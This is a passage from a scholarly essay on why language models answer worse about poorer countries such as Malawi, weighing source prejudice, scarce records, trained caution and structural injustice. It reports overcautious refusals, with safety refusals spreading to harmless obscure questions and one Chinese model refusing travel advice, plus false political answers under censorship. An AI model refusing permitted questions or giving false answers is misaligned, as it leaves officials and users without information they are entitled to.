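A discount could next enter when developers decide which web pages to keep. Many now use a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes how developers build one. They first have a large language model score a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, using a list of criteria. They then train the small model to imitate those scores, because running the large one on billions of pages would be too expensive. Finally, they run the small model on all the pages they have collected and discard those that score below a threshold, often 3.

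Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested three of these classifiers by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier, and by more on the other two. The new style moved roughly 5% to 7% of pages over the threshold, depending on the classifier. FineWeb-Edu also scored some subjects, such as science, much higher than others.

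Classifiers can learn even less relevant features. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes one that gave shorter texts higher scores because its training examples of good text happened to be short.

None of these tests compared countries, but they show how a classifier could put a country at a disadvantage without any information about where a page came from. If Malawian ministries mostly publish circulars and tables, and foreign organisations write polished overviews of Malawi, the classifier will tend to keep the overviews. Someone who holds the prejudice view could say that the bias entered earlier, when developers decided what good writing looks like. But the minutes of an English parish council would probably score badly too, so a low score for a plain style is closer to Fricker's careless web search than to the jury's treatment of Tom Robinson.

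The most detailed evidence on countries concerns older filters. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites, mostly in English, that had a page about their creators, and inferred a country for 6.5 million of the sites from those pages. They then ran ten filters of the kinds developers had used for models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA. Some scored a page by its similarity to Wikipedia or other approved text, one applied simple rules about length and repetition, and others checked whether the page was in English.

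Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. One of the language filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed English with another language, while others were in English but contained names the filter did not recognise. The simple rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. Sub-Saharan Africa was not among the five regions that lost most under these rules, and Central Asia was among the five that lost least. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's filter scores and its gross domestic product.

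Their results by subject are also mildly reassuring for questions about government. The simple rules removed only 19% of pages about law, a smaller share than for almost any other subject. Another filter, trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, kept 30% of the pages from people who called themselves mayors when the researchers set it to keep only the top tenth of all pages.

There is some evidence of a bias towards wealth within the United States. Lucy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with American high-school newspapers, in which GPT-3's quality filter was more likely to accept writing from richer, more educated and more urban areas. A similar bias could exist between countries without their own study detecting it, because they looked only at sites that were mostly in English and had a page about their creators. This excludes any ministry that publishes in another language or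 has no website.

Newer work has not settled the matter. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that extending an English classifier to other languages does not in itself add regional or cultural bias, "provided the base English classifier and embedding models are unbiased". But the prejudice view disputes that the English classifier is unbiased. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested filters that remove harmful text and found that in four cases out of five they removed mentions of Western women more than those of any other group. These filters may well be unfair, but not in the direction the prejudice view predicts.

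A fair test would take similar documents from many governments, such as audit reports or procurement laws, and compare how current classifiers score them. None of these studies did that. Their results suggest that filters penalise certain styles, subjects and mixtures of languages, which may hurt some Southern sources badly, but they do not show a general discount on sources from poorer countries.

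### Prejudice against a subject

The argument so far has been about Southern authors, but the measured gap is in answers about Southern countries, whoever wrote the sources. Content-based testimonial injustice, which Davis (2021) describes in *A Tale of Two Injustices*, fits this gap better. In this form of injustice, the hearer is prejudiced about the topic rather than the speaker.

In one of Davis's examples, Preston, a doctor, starts telling colleagues about a conference session on fibromyalgia, a condition that causes chronic pain. Another doctor, James, interrupts to say that such patients only want attention and that there is a reason the condition "only affects women". James dismisses Preston because he associates the topic with women and thinks badly of women who report pain, though he has nothing against Preston himself. Preston loses credibility, the other doctors miss something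 useful, and the patients lose a chance to have their illness understood.

According to Davis, a topic can become associated with a group when people assume that members of the group are the ones who discuss it, that it serves the group's interests, or that it requires the level of ability they attribute to the group. For example, a reader might assume that only Malawians write about public administration in Malawi, that only Malawians need to know about it, or that it is less demanding than the study of government in general. Davis also quotes the philosopher Charles Mills, who argued that people judge places by who lives there and then judge the inhabitants by the place, so that each prejudice supports the other.

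This could explain why a Danish economist's excellent report on Malawian procurement gets little attention, and why the same ideas get more under a more prestigious name. Davis cites the black feminist philosopher V. Denise James, who found that other philosophers were less suspicious of her work once she presented it as a development of John Dewey's. A Malawian auditor's finding might similarly get more attention once the World Bank repeats it.

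Content-based injustice also requires a different test. Davis points out that anonymous marking and peer review can protect people from prejudice about their identity but not about their subject, because nobody can anonymize a paper's content. A source swap could miss this prejudice for the same reason. If a model gives little weight to anything about Malawi, changing the author from a Malawian to a Dane will make no difference. A researcher would have to change the country the text describes while keeping the author and the rest of the wording fixed.

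Davis's concept still requires someone whose contribution is dismissed, so it does not cover a poor answer caused by missing training text. It would apply if the model, or the people who produced its training text, had good material about Malawi and gave it too little credit because it was about Malawi.

### What models associate with poorer countries

Models do make unfavourable judgements about poorer places. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, asked models to rate locations around the world. On matters with a known answer, the models' rankings could be very accurate, correlating with the true ranking at up to 0.89. But the models also rated poorer places, including most of Africa, lower on attractiveness, morality and intelligence, with correlations for this bias of up to 0.70.

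Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) found something similar in a much larger test from 2025, reported in *The silicon gaze*. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 20.3 million questions such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" and required it to choose one. Comparing all 197 countries and territories on one quality took 38,612 questions, because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the model rejected it both times. When they asked where people were smarter, the model's answers put every high-income country in the top group, most African countries in the lowest, and Chad last.

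The model chose inconsistently, or refused to choose, in about 16% of comparisons between countries. This happened most often on insulting questions, such as which people were uglier or more stupid, and least often on questions about whole societies, including their safety, corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to avoid insulting people but not to avoid judging countries. If so, the unfavourable judgements that remain are on the subjects an official is most likely to ask about.

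Forcing a choice makes small preferences look large. A model that leans very slightly towards Germany will choose Germany every time, even though in ordinary use it might decline to choose or give a balanced answer. Kerche and colleagues also think the rankings have different causes. They attribute the ranking for intelligence mainly to the phrases that often appear alongside a country's name. For art and bread, they emphasise how much text the model has about each place, and note that the lowest-ranked countries, Brunei and the Marshall Islands, have very small populations. Of these causes, only the association between countries and phrases resembles a learned prejudice.

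Models also write less warmly about poorer countries when they aren't forced to choose. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT Exhibits Bias Toward Developed Countries Over Developing Ones*, asked GPT-3.5 for ten sentences of thoughts on each of 20 countries, the ten highest and ten lowest on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Software scored the words from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The average score was positive for both groups but lower for the least developed countries, with a likely range of 0.04 to 0.10, compared with 0.13 to 0.20 for the most developed.

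This difference may not be a bias. The poorer group included Somalia, Yemen and South Sudan, and an accurate description of a country at war will contain more negative words than one of Switzerland. *From Charts to Fair Narratives* (2025) avoids much of this problem by comparing what models write about chart data when the country name is changed. GPT-4o-mini tended to describe the data more negatively when the country was low-income, with phrases such as "persistent economic instability". This is close to the test needed for Davis's concept, although it measures the tone of an answer rather than how much credibility the model gives the data. Adding a positive sentence to the instructions noticeably improved the tone.

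*Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) bears more directly on whose ideas a model uses. Between September 2025 and February 2026, McKenna and Tshuma gave 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, most of them asking for short stories about characters with South African names. Characters with black African names tended to struggle against poverty, while those with Afrikaner names had university places and detailed plans.

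For the other 16 prompts, each chatbot answered four questions about development, such as how African countries can achieve it. The answers resembled mainstream development economics and listed needs such as better governance and infrastructure. None mentioned Samir Amin, Frantz Fanon or Achille Mbembe, who have all challenged the usual idea of development. One of Claude's answers mentioned Dambisa Moyo's *Dead Aid*, but only as an example of the debate over whether aid works.

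The omission matters to an official who wants to know how Africans have thought about the problem, but it does not show that the models ranked African thinkers too low. McKenna and Tshuma do not report how often the answers named European or American thinkers. If the chatbots named hardly anyone, the absence of Amin is not surprising. McKenna and Tshuma also note that models can write about African thinkers when asked, and suggest that these thinkers rarely come up because they are such a small part of the training text, which would explain the omission without a prejudiced discount.

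### From a low opinion of a country to distrust of its sources

A model that is unfairly biased against Malawi might still treat some Malawian sources as credible. Associating Malawi with corruption might make the model more likely to accept the Auditor General's report of financial irregularities and less likely to accept a ministry's statement that it had followed every procurement rule.

Doubting the ministry would not necessarily be unfair either, because some governments publish unreliable figures. To show a credibility deficit, a researcher has to know both how reliable the source is and how much weight the model gives it. None of the studies of ratings and descriptions measured reliability or weight.

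A model could also discount Malawian sources without having learned a negative view of Malawi. If its training text cites the World Bank far more often than the National Audit Office, it may learn to rely on the World Bank whenever the two disagree, even if everything it writes about Malawi is warm and respectful. The model's ratings and descriptions would not reveal this discount, but a test that swaps the source of a claim could.

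## The view that missing records and trained caution explain the gap

A model could answer badly about Malawi even if nobody had ever doubted a Malawian source. Its training text may have contained too little about the country for it to recall the answer. Its developer may have trained it to decline when unsure, or a government may have required the developer to stop it from discussing certain subjects. If these causes account for the whole gap, a credibility deficit isn't needed to explain it.

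### Recall of rare facts

The main evidence on recall comes from models that are now old. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model's accuracy on a question depends on how many documents in its training text bear on the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. This method is rough; in a sample of the matching documents that they read, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

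Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, got about 25% of trivia questions right when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The questions about rare facts don't seem to have been harder in themselves, since people given the necessary text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model from scratch twice, the second time after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had started with many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had started with few, because the model had already got most of those wrong. This suggests that having more relevant documents in the training data causes higher accuracy.

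*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) found that each appearance of a fact in training raises the probability the model gives it, and that forgetting then reduces the increase, which is why repetition matters so much. Suppose 9,000 training documents name the Government Accountability Office as the auditor of American federal agencies, and three say that the Auditor General audits public procurement in Malawi. If training lasts 90 days and the documents come in random order, the American fact would appear about 100 times a day and the Malawian one about once a month. The American fact would usually reappear before much of the increase was lost, while the increase for the Malawian fact would have weeks to fade.

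The pretraining penalty also favours the American fact. Raising the probability of the right words from 0.01 to 0.9 lowers the penalty by about 4.5 each time they appear. The total reduction is 40,500 for the American fact and 13.5 for the Malawian one, so training adjusts the model far more to get the American fact right.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare facts, add that a model in training can often lower its penalty by predicting a common phrase instead of the rare truth. In their example, it learns that somebody born in eighteenth-century France was probably a peasant. For Malawi, the common phrase might be "the procurement authority", and the model would then confuse the regulator with the auditor, which could mislead an official.

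Plenty of text about a country does not ensure that a model can answer specific questions about it. For questions with fewer than five relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning only the subject of the question no longer predicted accuracy. A model could be trained on thousands of pages about Malawi's lake, elections and aid projects and still be unable to name the body that audits the country's contracts.

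This view fits several measured results. In the African test by Afolabi and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered nearly all the questions about capitals, leaders and other prominent political facts, but only about a quarter of those about statistics. Most survey results appear on very few pages, while the names of capitals appear on a great many. A general distrust of African sources would not by itself produce this difference, although a model can learn the names of capitals without African sources.

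Models also do badly on some questions about rich countries. They confidently cited the wrong articles of a data-protection law from Saudi Arabia, a high-income country, and were less accurate on local than on federal questions about public services in the United States, Canada and Australia. Prejudice against poorer countries does not explain either result, but a shortage of text on these subjects could.

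### Surveys never taken and laws on paper

A fact cannot recur in training text if nobody recorded it. The World Bank scores national statistical systems from 0 to 100 on criteria such as whether a country runs regular surveys and puts the results online. Its *New Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI) data release* (2025) covers 188 economies. Europe, North America and Australia lead, while Sub-Saharan Africa and small island states lag. Between 2016 and 2024, the average score rose by 10 percentage points in low-income countries and 12 in high-income ones. Global progress stalled with COVID-19 and has been weakest in the censuses and surveys that produce the figures.

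As a result, many official figures are old. Prinsloo and Stacy (2026), in *Data for Development*, report that in nearly six out of ten low- and middle-income economies, the latest poverty survey is more than five years old. For the typical economy in this group, the latest health survey dates from 2015.

Estimates that fill the gaps can be far off. A projection from a 2018 survey put Nigeria's 2022 poverty rate at 34.8%, but a survey taken in 2022 put it at 41.8%. The World Bank added the new result to its poverty database only in 2025. Until then, a model that gave the lower figure would have been repeating the best available estimate, but the figure was seven percentage points too low.

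Missing surveys cannot explain the errors models made on *WorldBench*, however, because Moayeri and colleagues asked only for figures that the World Bank had published. The explanation would have to be that some figures are repeated more often than others in the training data. Newspapers and reports constantly quote the American unemployment rate, while Malawi's may appear on only a few database pages. This is plausible, but showing it would require counting the pages, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia.

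The problem with laws is access, because governments do write them down. Many publish new laws, regulations and official notices in a gazette. In African countries, according to Badeva-Bright's *African LIIs and Laws.Africa are building the largest free and open access* (2020), the gazette is often very hard to find and generally available only on paper and for a fee. Laws.Africa's *Open Access to African Legal Information* cites an index in which more than 90% of the African countries surveyed did not provide the essentials of free access to laws, judgments and gazettes. Laws.Africa helps governments publish their laws, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but library records also suggest that access is poor.

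IALS's *government gazettes*, a guide from a legal research institute in London, lists a free website with gazettes from 22 African jurisdictions. The files are PDFs, which may yield no usable text if they are scanned images. *Gazettes Africa*, the Polish Academy of Sciences' catalogue record for the site, also shows gaps in the holdings, with Malawi's gazettes starting in 2010 and Angola's jumping from 1931 to 1977.

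Other digitised gazettes are in a database for member institutions, according to the Center for Research Libraries' *African Official Gazettes Digitized by LLMC*, so a developer who copies only public pages would miss them. We Are Tech Africa's *Chad digitizes official gazette in push to modernize public administration* reports that Chad is digitising its gazette, partly to make public procurement more transparent.

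Malawi's 2003 and 2017 procurement Acts are online, so a model could learn the main rules even if the gazette is missing. But it could still lack the regulations and notices that put an Act into practice, which officials often need to know about.

Models have little text to learn from in many local languages. Badhe and colleagues cite research in which models did much worse in African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi. Words in these languages are also split into many fragments, because developers design tokens mainly around English. But these problems explain less about weaker answers on countries that publish their laws and statistics in English. In the Nigerian test by Afolabi and colleagues, the language of the question mattered much less than the country it was about.

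### Public attitudes and internet use

If models learn mainly from the web, they should reflect people who are online better than people who are not. Gao, Feng and Jahng (2025), in *Implicit bias in digital health*, tested this with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. They used 42 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, to gauge attitudes that affect public health. One asked whether the government should put more money into health or reduce taxes. Each model answered every question 100 times, and the researchers compared the distribution of its answers with the distribution among people in ten countries. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, so identical distributions score 1.

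All four models, in English and Chinese, scored higher for countries where more people use the internet, after adjustment for official language. GPT-5's median score in English was 0.63 for internet users and 0.58 for non-users. Every model also matched people with university degrees better than those without. Age did not fit the pattern, since most models matched people over 50 better than younger people. Gao and colleagues suggest that newspapers and books contain enough about older people's health to make up for what older people do not post themselves.

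These results measure whose views a model's default answers resemble, so they do not show that models know less about countries with fewer people online. The questions named no country, and the researchers compared the same answers with the opinions of all ten populations. When they told GPT-5 to answer as a Lebanese woman over 50, its score for that group rose from 0.32 to 0.66. The model evidently had some information about these women's views that its default answers did not reflect. An official who asked specifically about Lebanon might get a much better answer than the default score suggests.

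The evidence about countries is also thin. Gao and colleagues call it exploratory because it covers only ten countries. They did not offer "don't know" as an answer, so their results leave out non-answers. They also say they used the versions available in May 2024, but none of the four models had been released by then, so at least one detail of the reported method is wrong.

### Training a model to decline

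When a model recalls a fact poorly, its later training affects whether it guesses or declines. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*c* for a wrong answer. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than declining only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 3, that threshold is 75%.

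Suppose the model has a 90% chance of correctly naming Denmark's public auditor and a 30% chance of naming Malawi's. It will answer about Denmark and decline about Malawi, although the developer set the same rule for both. The official in Lilongwe loses a correct answer three times in ten but avoids a false one the other seven, so declining is usually the right response. A higher non-answer rate for poorer countries could therefore result from good training combined with poor recall.

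In practice, according to Badhe and colleagues, developers base their scoring on a small set of examples that mostly cover common subjects. The model learns to hedge or abstain on obscure questions, or to give a generic reply that leaves out the rare detail. They also cite studies in which heavy training made models worse at judging their own accuracy on rare facts, and in which safety refusals spread to obscure but harmless questions. Some of those refusals will be mistakes, because the model could have answered.

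Researchers could separate sensible caution from unfair caution by making a model guess at the questions it had declined. If its guesses were right as rarely for Malawi as for Denmark, it was probably applying the same standard to both. If they were often right for Malawi but rarely for Denmark, its threshold for answering was higher for Malawi, possibly because of something it learned about the country.

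Trained caution can explain little of the gap measured so far. Apart from GPT-4o's non-answers to Mahajan's trade questions, most of the failures were wrong answers, as in Hung's larger audit. The models in Alrajeh's study were nearly as confident in their false citations as in their correct ones, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers to withhold.

Some tests even encourage guessing. Afolabi and colleagues, for example, counted a refusal as a wrong answer. This makes *c* zero, so guessing never lowers a model's score. A developer who wanted high scores on such tests would train a model to answer everything.

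### Political restriction

Governments can also make models decline questions about topics with plenty of text available. China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that harms the nation's image or incites the overturn of the socialist system, and require companies to pass a security assessment before offering certain services to the public. Pan and Xu (2026) tested whether such rules affect answers in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, most of them 100 times each. Some questions concerned protests and dissidents, while 30 covered less sensitive matters that the Chinese government allows people to discuss.

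When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu considered whether the training text could explain the difference between Chinese and American models, since decades of censorship have removed much of this material from the Chinese web. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which fits that explanation, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. That second gap also shrank on the 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of skill or data is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, which refused least among the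 Chinese models, was based on a version released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu say that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals.

If a company withholds what it knows to be true, the dissidents suffer a serious wrong, but not testimonial injustice by Fricker's later definition. The company is closer to Ripley than to the jurors who convicted Robinson.

Political restriction probably explains little about answers on Malawi. The study covered one country's politics, and the two Chinese models in Hung's larger audit almost never declined to give figures on AI governance. The restrictions could still reach an official far from China, as Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies may unknowingly pass them on when they build products on Chinese models. They also warn that refusals can spread to ordinary subjects. DeepSeek refused their request for travel advice about one section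 of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao.

### Whether past disregard caused the scarcity

Someone who holds the prejudice view can accept most of this and ask why the records are scarce. On this argument, how often a fact appears depends partly on whom people believed. If 9,000 documents repeat a fact, thousands of writers thought it worth repeating, but a fact found in only three may be rare because journalists and scholars abroad did not take the Auditor General's reports seriously enough to quote them.

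Decisions about what to preserve raise a similar worry. In April 2025, the University of Groningen Library's *Trial* (2025) announced access to *Colonial Law in Africa*, a digitised collection of African government gazettes from 1808 to 1966. These gazettes contain what colonial administrations chose to publish. The free website's gazettes for Malawi, which became independent in 1964, start in 2010, although its Kenyan gazettes go back to 1906, with gaps. If funders or archivists neglected records from after independence because they assumed that African officials had little worth recording, that would be pre-emptive testimonial injustice. The dates alone do not show why anyone made these choices.

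A defender of the scarcity view can point to causes other than prejudice. Surveys are expensive, and richer countries can hire more statisticians. National decisions also matter. According to the World Bank's 2025 release, Burkina Faso and Senegal have much better statistical systems than expected for their incomes, while Equatorial Guinea and Libya have worse ones. Foreign prejudice is unlikely to explain that difference.

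The defender can also argue that developers did not create most of the scarcity. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections of training text and found that largely the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. No single developer's preferences could have produced that similarity. But all five collections were mainly in English, so the similarity could also reflect a shared bias.

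Even if past prejudice caused the scarcity of records, a model might not discount the Southern sources it has. The remedy depends on which of these problems explains the gap. If records are missing, governments and donors can pay for surveys and scan gazettes, and a model that receives the right document should answer nearly as well about Malawi as about Denmark. Supplying more documents will help less if the model gives Malawian sources too little weight.

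Evidence about scarcity cannot rule out a credibility deficit for Global South sources. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents regardless of who wrote them. They could have found the same rise in accuracy with the number of documents even if models learned a fact better from a World Bank page than from the same page published by Malawi's National Audit Office.

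## The view that the wrong lies in institutions and shared concepts

On this view, an injustice does lie behind some weak answers, but it is in how institutions gather knowledge and the concepts they use to ask for it, rather than in how much speakers are believed. Malawi's auditors could suffer this injustice even if everyone who read their reports believed them. Perhaps nobody asked for their knowledge, or the official's question was framed in a way that excluded it.

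### Auditors whom nobody asks

Pre-emptive testimonial injustice happens when prejudice about people's credibility keeps others from asking for their word. Fricker's example in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* is the murder of Stephen Lawrence. On 22 April 1993, a white gang attacked Lawrence and Duwayne Brooks, two young black men, at a London bus stop and stabbed Lawrence to death. Brooks was the main witness, but the police assumed there had been a fight and treated him as part of the trouble. The only senior officer there before the ambulance came did not try to find out from him what had happened. When Brooks did speak, the police took his distress for aggression and gave his account little weight. Fricker counts both failures as testimonial injustice, but only the failure to ask is pre-emptive.

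Something similar could happen when a company builds a test of what models know about public administration. It might hire former World Bank staff to write the questions on Malawi and check the answers, rather than ask Malawi's National Audit Office. This is pre-emptive testimonial injustice if the company passes over the office because it assumes that Malawian officials are incompetent or dishonest, but not if it has never heard of the office.

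The company would end up with the same test either way. Swapping sources could not reveal the injustice, because the auditors would have written nothing in which to swap them.

Institutions can also exclude people as hearers. Carmona (2022), in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other*, calls it a testimonial void when someone withholds information because they wrongly assume the other person could do nothing useful with it. Schools in Franco's Spain, for example, gave girls a separate curriculum that prepared them to be wives and mothers. Carmona also finds a testimonial void in *The Talented Mr Ripley*, where the men agree not to tell Marge the sordid facts about her fiancé's life. They misjudge what she can cope with, so giving her word more credit would not solve the problem.

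A lender might send its full review of Malawi's procurement system to the finance ministry and only a two-page summary to district councils. If its staff withheld the full review because they assumed that district officials could not follow the detail, this would be a testimonial void. Withholding it could also affect a language model, because developers cannot collect a review that never goes online. Carmona allows that arrogance or carelessness, and not only prejudice, can produce a void, and Carmona's earlier paper on the idea includes cases in which nobody is to blame.

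Carmona's remedy is for the hearer to talk to the speaker and find out what the speaker knows and needs. Fricker suggests that hearers who cannot tell how far prejudice has affected them may have to suspend judgement. Carmona objects that this leaves the speaker no better off than the injustice did. The same objection applies to a developer who responds to worries about bias by training a model to say less about Malawi.

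### Injustice without a prejudiced person

Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, accepts that individual virtue matters but argues that social systems also need to be just in how they gather and assess testimony. Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson*, explains that this argument depends on a distinction between transactional injustice, which happens between individuals, and structural injustice, which arises from the way a society or institution works and can occur even when individuals behave innocently.

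Schlüter (2021), in *Resisting Epistemic Injustices*, sets out the three mechanisms in Anderson's argument:

- **Markers of credibility.** People judge speakers by signs such as a degree or a "correct" accent, which disadvantaged groups have less chance to acquire.
- **Ethnocentrism.** People tend to favour members of their own group, including when they decide whom to believe.
- **Shared-reality bias.** People who deal mainly with each other come to interpret the world in the same way, and then find outsiders hard to understand.

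Anderson thinks these habits do most of their harm when society keeps unequal groups apart. If the people who run universities and courts rarely meet members of a poorer group, their ordinary preference for familiar people keeps that group's testimony out.

This explanation fits the evidence from academic publishing better than prejudice against the South does. Ethnocentrism in Anderson's sense would lead reviewers everywhere to favour their compatriots, as Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy found, even if no reviewer thought badly of Malawians. But the effect on authors from the poorest countries would be small.

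Quality classifiers may also treat polished writing as a sign of credibility, and a foreign consultancy can afford such writing more easily than a district council can.

None of this is testimonial injustice under Fricker's original definition unless prejudice is involved. But in her keynote abstract for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, she describes an expanded conception that includes a structural form, and credits it to Anderson. The drawback of the wider definition is that if innocent habits are enough, finding a structural injustice reveals little about how a model, or anyone else, judges a particular Malawian source.

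Anderson's remedy is integration, meaning that groups mix on equal terms in every area of life. For language models, this might mean that Malawian auditors help write the tests and judge the replies. Schlüter objects that oppressed groups have often needed spaces of their own, away from powerful people, to develop ideas that challenge the usual ones. African auditors might do better to agree among themselves on what makes a good answer before they meet with a developer in California.

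### A question with no good answer

Shared concepts can shut people out even after someone has asked for their views. Schlüter reports the philosopher José Medina's point that marginalised groups often understand their own experience perfectly well, but have trouble explaining it to people who do not share their concepts. Medina's point corrects the impression Fricker's example of sexual harassment might give, that the people affected always lack the concept too.

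Land is a good example. Suppose the government plans a road across a field in a fictional Malawian village, and a donor's rules require it to compensate the owner. An official asks a model who owns the field and whether the title is secure. A chief gave the field to a family two generations ago. A woman now farms it and will pass it on to her daughters, but she may not sell it to a stranger. Her neighbours may graze goats there after the harvest. Nobody has registered a title.

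The official's question assumes that one person holds all the rights to the field. The model could reply in at least three ways:

- It could say that the field has no legal owner, in which case the government pays nobody.
- It could name the chief, who controls the allocation of land. The chief then gets the money and the woman loses her livelihood.
- It could name the woman. This is the best of the three answers, but the neighbours lose their grazing and get nothing.

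Each reply uses a reasonable meaning of "owner", but none identifies everyone the road will harm. The official would learn more by asking who may farm the field, graze it, allocate it and inherit it. Similarly, if a donor's questionnaire counts only cases in state courts, a district where chiefs settle most disputes, with appeals to a magistrate, would seem to have hardly any justice system.

The misfit is a hermeneutical injustice only if the villagers lacked a fair say in forming the donor's concepts. Christman adds that nobody can assume that every excluded point of view deserves a place. A chief who says that custom entitles him to the whole payment may be explaining local law or arguing for his own interests, and an outsider may not know which until the villagers have debated his claim.

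### Which country's institutions a model assumes

Models sometimes base their answers on the wrong country's institutions. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", without naming a country. They gave these to seven American and Chinese models in English and Chinese, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual researcher then labelled the country that each of the 2,520 replies assumed.

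When the instructions required a single answer, 74.5% of the replies in English used an American framework and 53.3% of those in Chinese used a Chinese one. Without that requirement, replies in English were often general or compared several countries. All seven models showed the same tendency. An official in Malawi who writes in English without naming the country could therefore get an answer based on American rules.

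This problem also affects richer countries. Wang and Suresh cite a report that Canadian accountants had to correct AI advice based on American tax law. The problem cannot explain the gap in accuracy on official statistics, because those tests named the country in every question. The remedy may be simple. Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is or state which country its answer covers, which is close to what Carmona recommends for people.

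### Mollema's taxonomy and the argument from colonial knowledge

*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) sorts the wrongs described in this literature into seven general kinds. Besides testimonial and hermeneutical injustice, they include shutting people out of a shared inquiry, controlling what evidence they can see, and not crediting their intellectual work. Mollema's example of uncredited work is the data labelling that AI companies outsource to poorer countries.

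Three narrower kinds concern concepts and generative AI. Mollema takes two of them from Kay and colleagues and adds generative hermeneutical erasure:

| Kind | What goes wrong | How it might look in the village |
|---|---|---|
| Generative hermeneutical ignorance | The model misrepresents a group's experience because its training data lacked the context | It describes the field as unused after the harvest |
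| Generative hermeneutical access | The model obstructs people's access to information, for example in a language that developers have neglected | A villager who asks in Chichewa gets a poorer answer than one who asks in English |
| Generative hermeneutical erasure | Models keep repeating dominant concepts until local ones fall out of use | Younger villagers talk only of owners and titles |

Mollema illustrates erasure with concepts of the Akan people of Ghana, including *okra*, which gives life to the body, and *ntoro*, a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT four general questions, such as what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children. None of the answers used the Akan concepts. Mollema accepts that models can define these concepts, but objects that models use them in explanations only when someone brings them up.

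That is a real difference between missing and unused knowledge, but four questions to one chatbot are weak evidence for it. The questions mentioned neither Ghana nor the Akan, so answering an unknown user from biology was sensible. A hint might have changed the answer, as one did when Gao and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as an older Lebanese woman.

The claim that erasure occurs is also a claim about what happens to people over many years, and Mollema offers no measurements of anyone losing a concept. One objection is that cultures share many ideas. For example, people everywhere reach for an umbrella when it looks like rain. Mollema replies that shared ideas are safe because they are common, and that erasure threatens those that only a few people hold.

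According to Mollema, the deeper cause is epistemic colonisation, in which one people's way of organising knowledge comes to dominate another's. Mollema draws on three philosophers and social theorists. Kwasi Wiredu argued that colonial languages brought patterns of thought that displaced distinctions Africans had inherited. Uchenna Okeja calls the process a "conceptual adjustment program", which recalls the structural adjustment programmes that international lenders attached to their loans. Boaventura de Sousa Santos uses the word "epistemicide" for the destruction of other ways of knowing. This can continue today without anyone intending it, because institutions can keep colonial habits after colonial rule has ended.

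If this is right, collecting more documents from Southern governments may not help much. If Malawi's land ministry has spent decades writing reports for donors, it may describe the country's villages in terms of owners and titles. A model could give these Malawian reports full credit and still learn nothing from them about grazing rights. But some concepts with foreign origins fit well. Malawi's auditors may find the idea of an independent audit as useful as their colleagues in London do.

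### Bias in the design of language technology

Helm and colleagues introduced the term "language modelling bias" for preferences for certain languages that developers build into their systems, usually without meaning to. This bias is different from a shortage of text. Swahili, for example, has separate words for raw and cooked rice. A dictionary database that links all languages through English meanings will merge the two, and adding more Swahili words will not separate them. A translation system may then translate an English compliment about a meal as praise for uncooked rice.

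Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, extend this work to 7,613 living languages and treat scarcity itself as a form of exclusion. They scored each language on its vitality, based on its number of native speakers and how well it is passed between generations, and on its presence in web pages, Wikipedia and other digital collections. Javanese, for example, has more than 69 million speakers but little digital content, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal of it.

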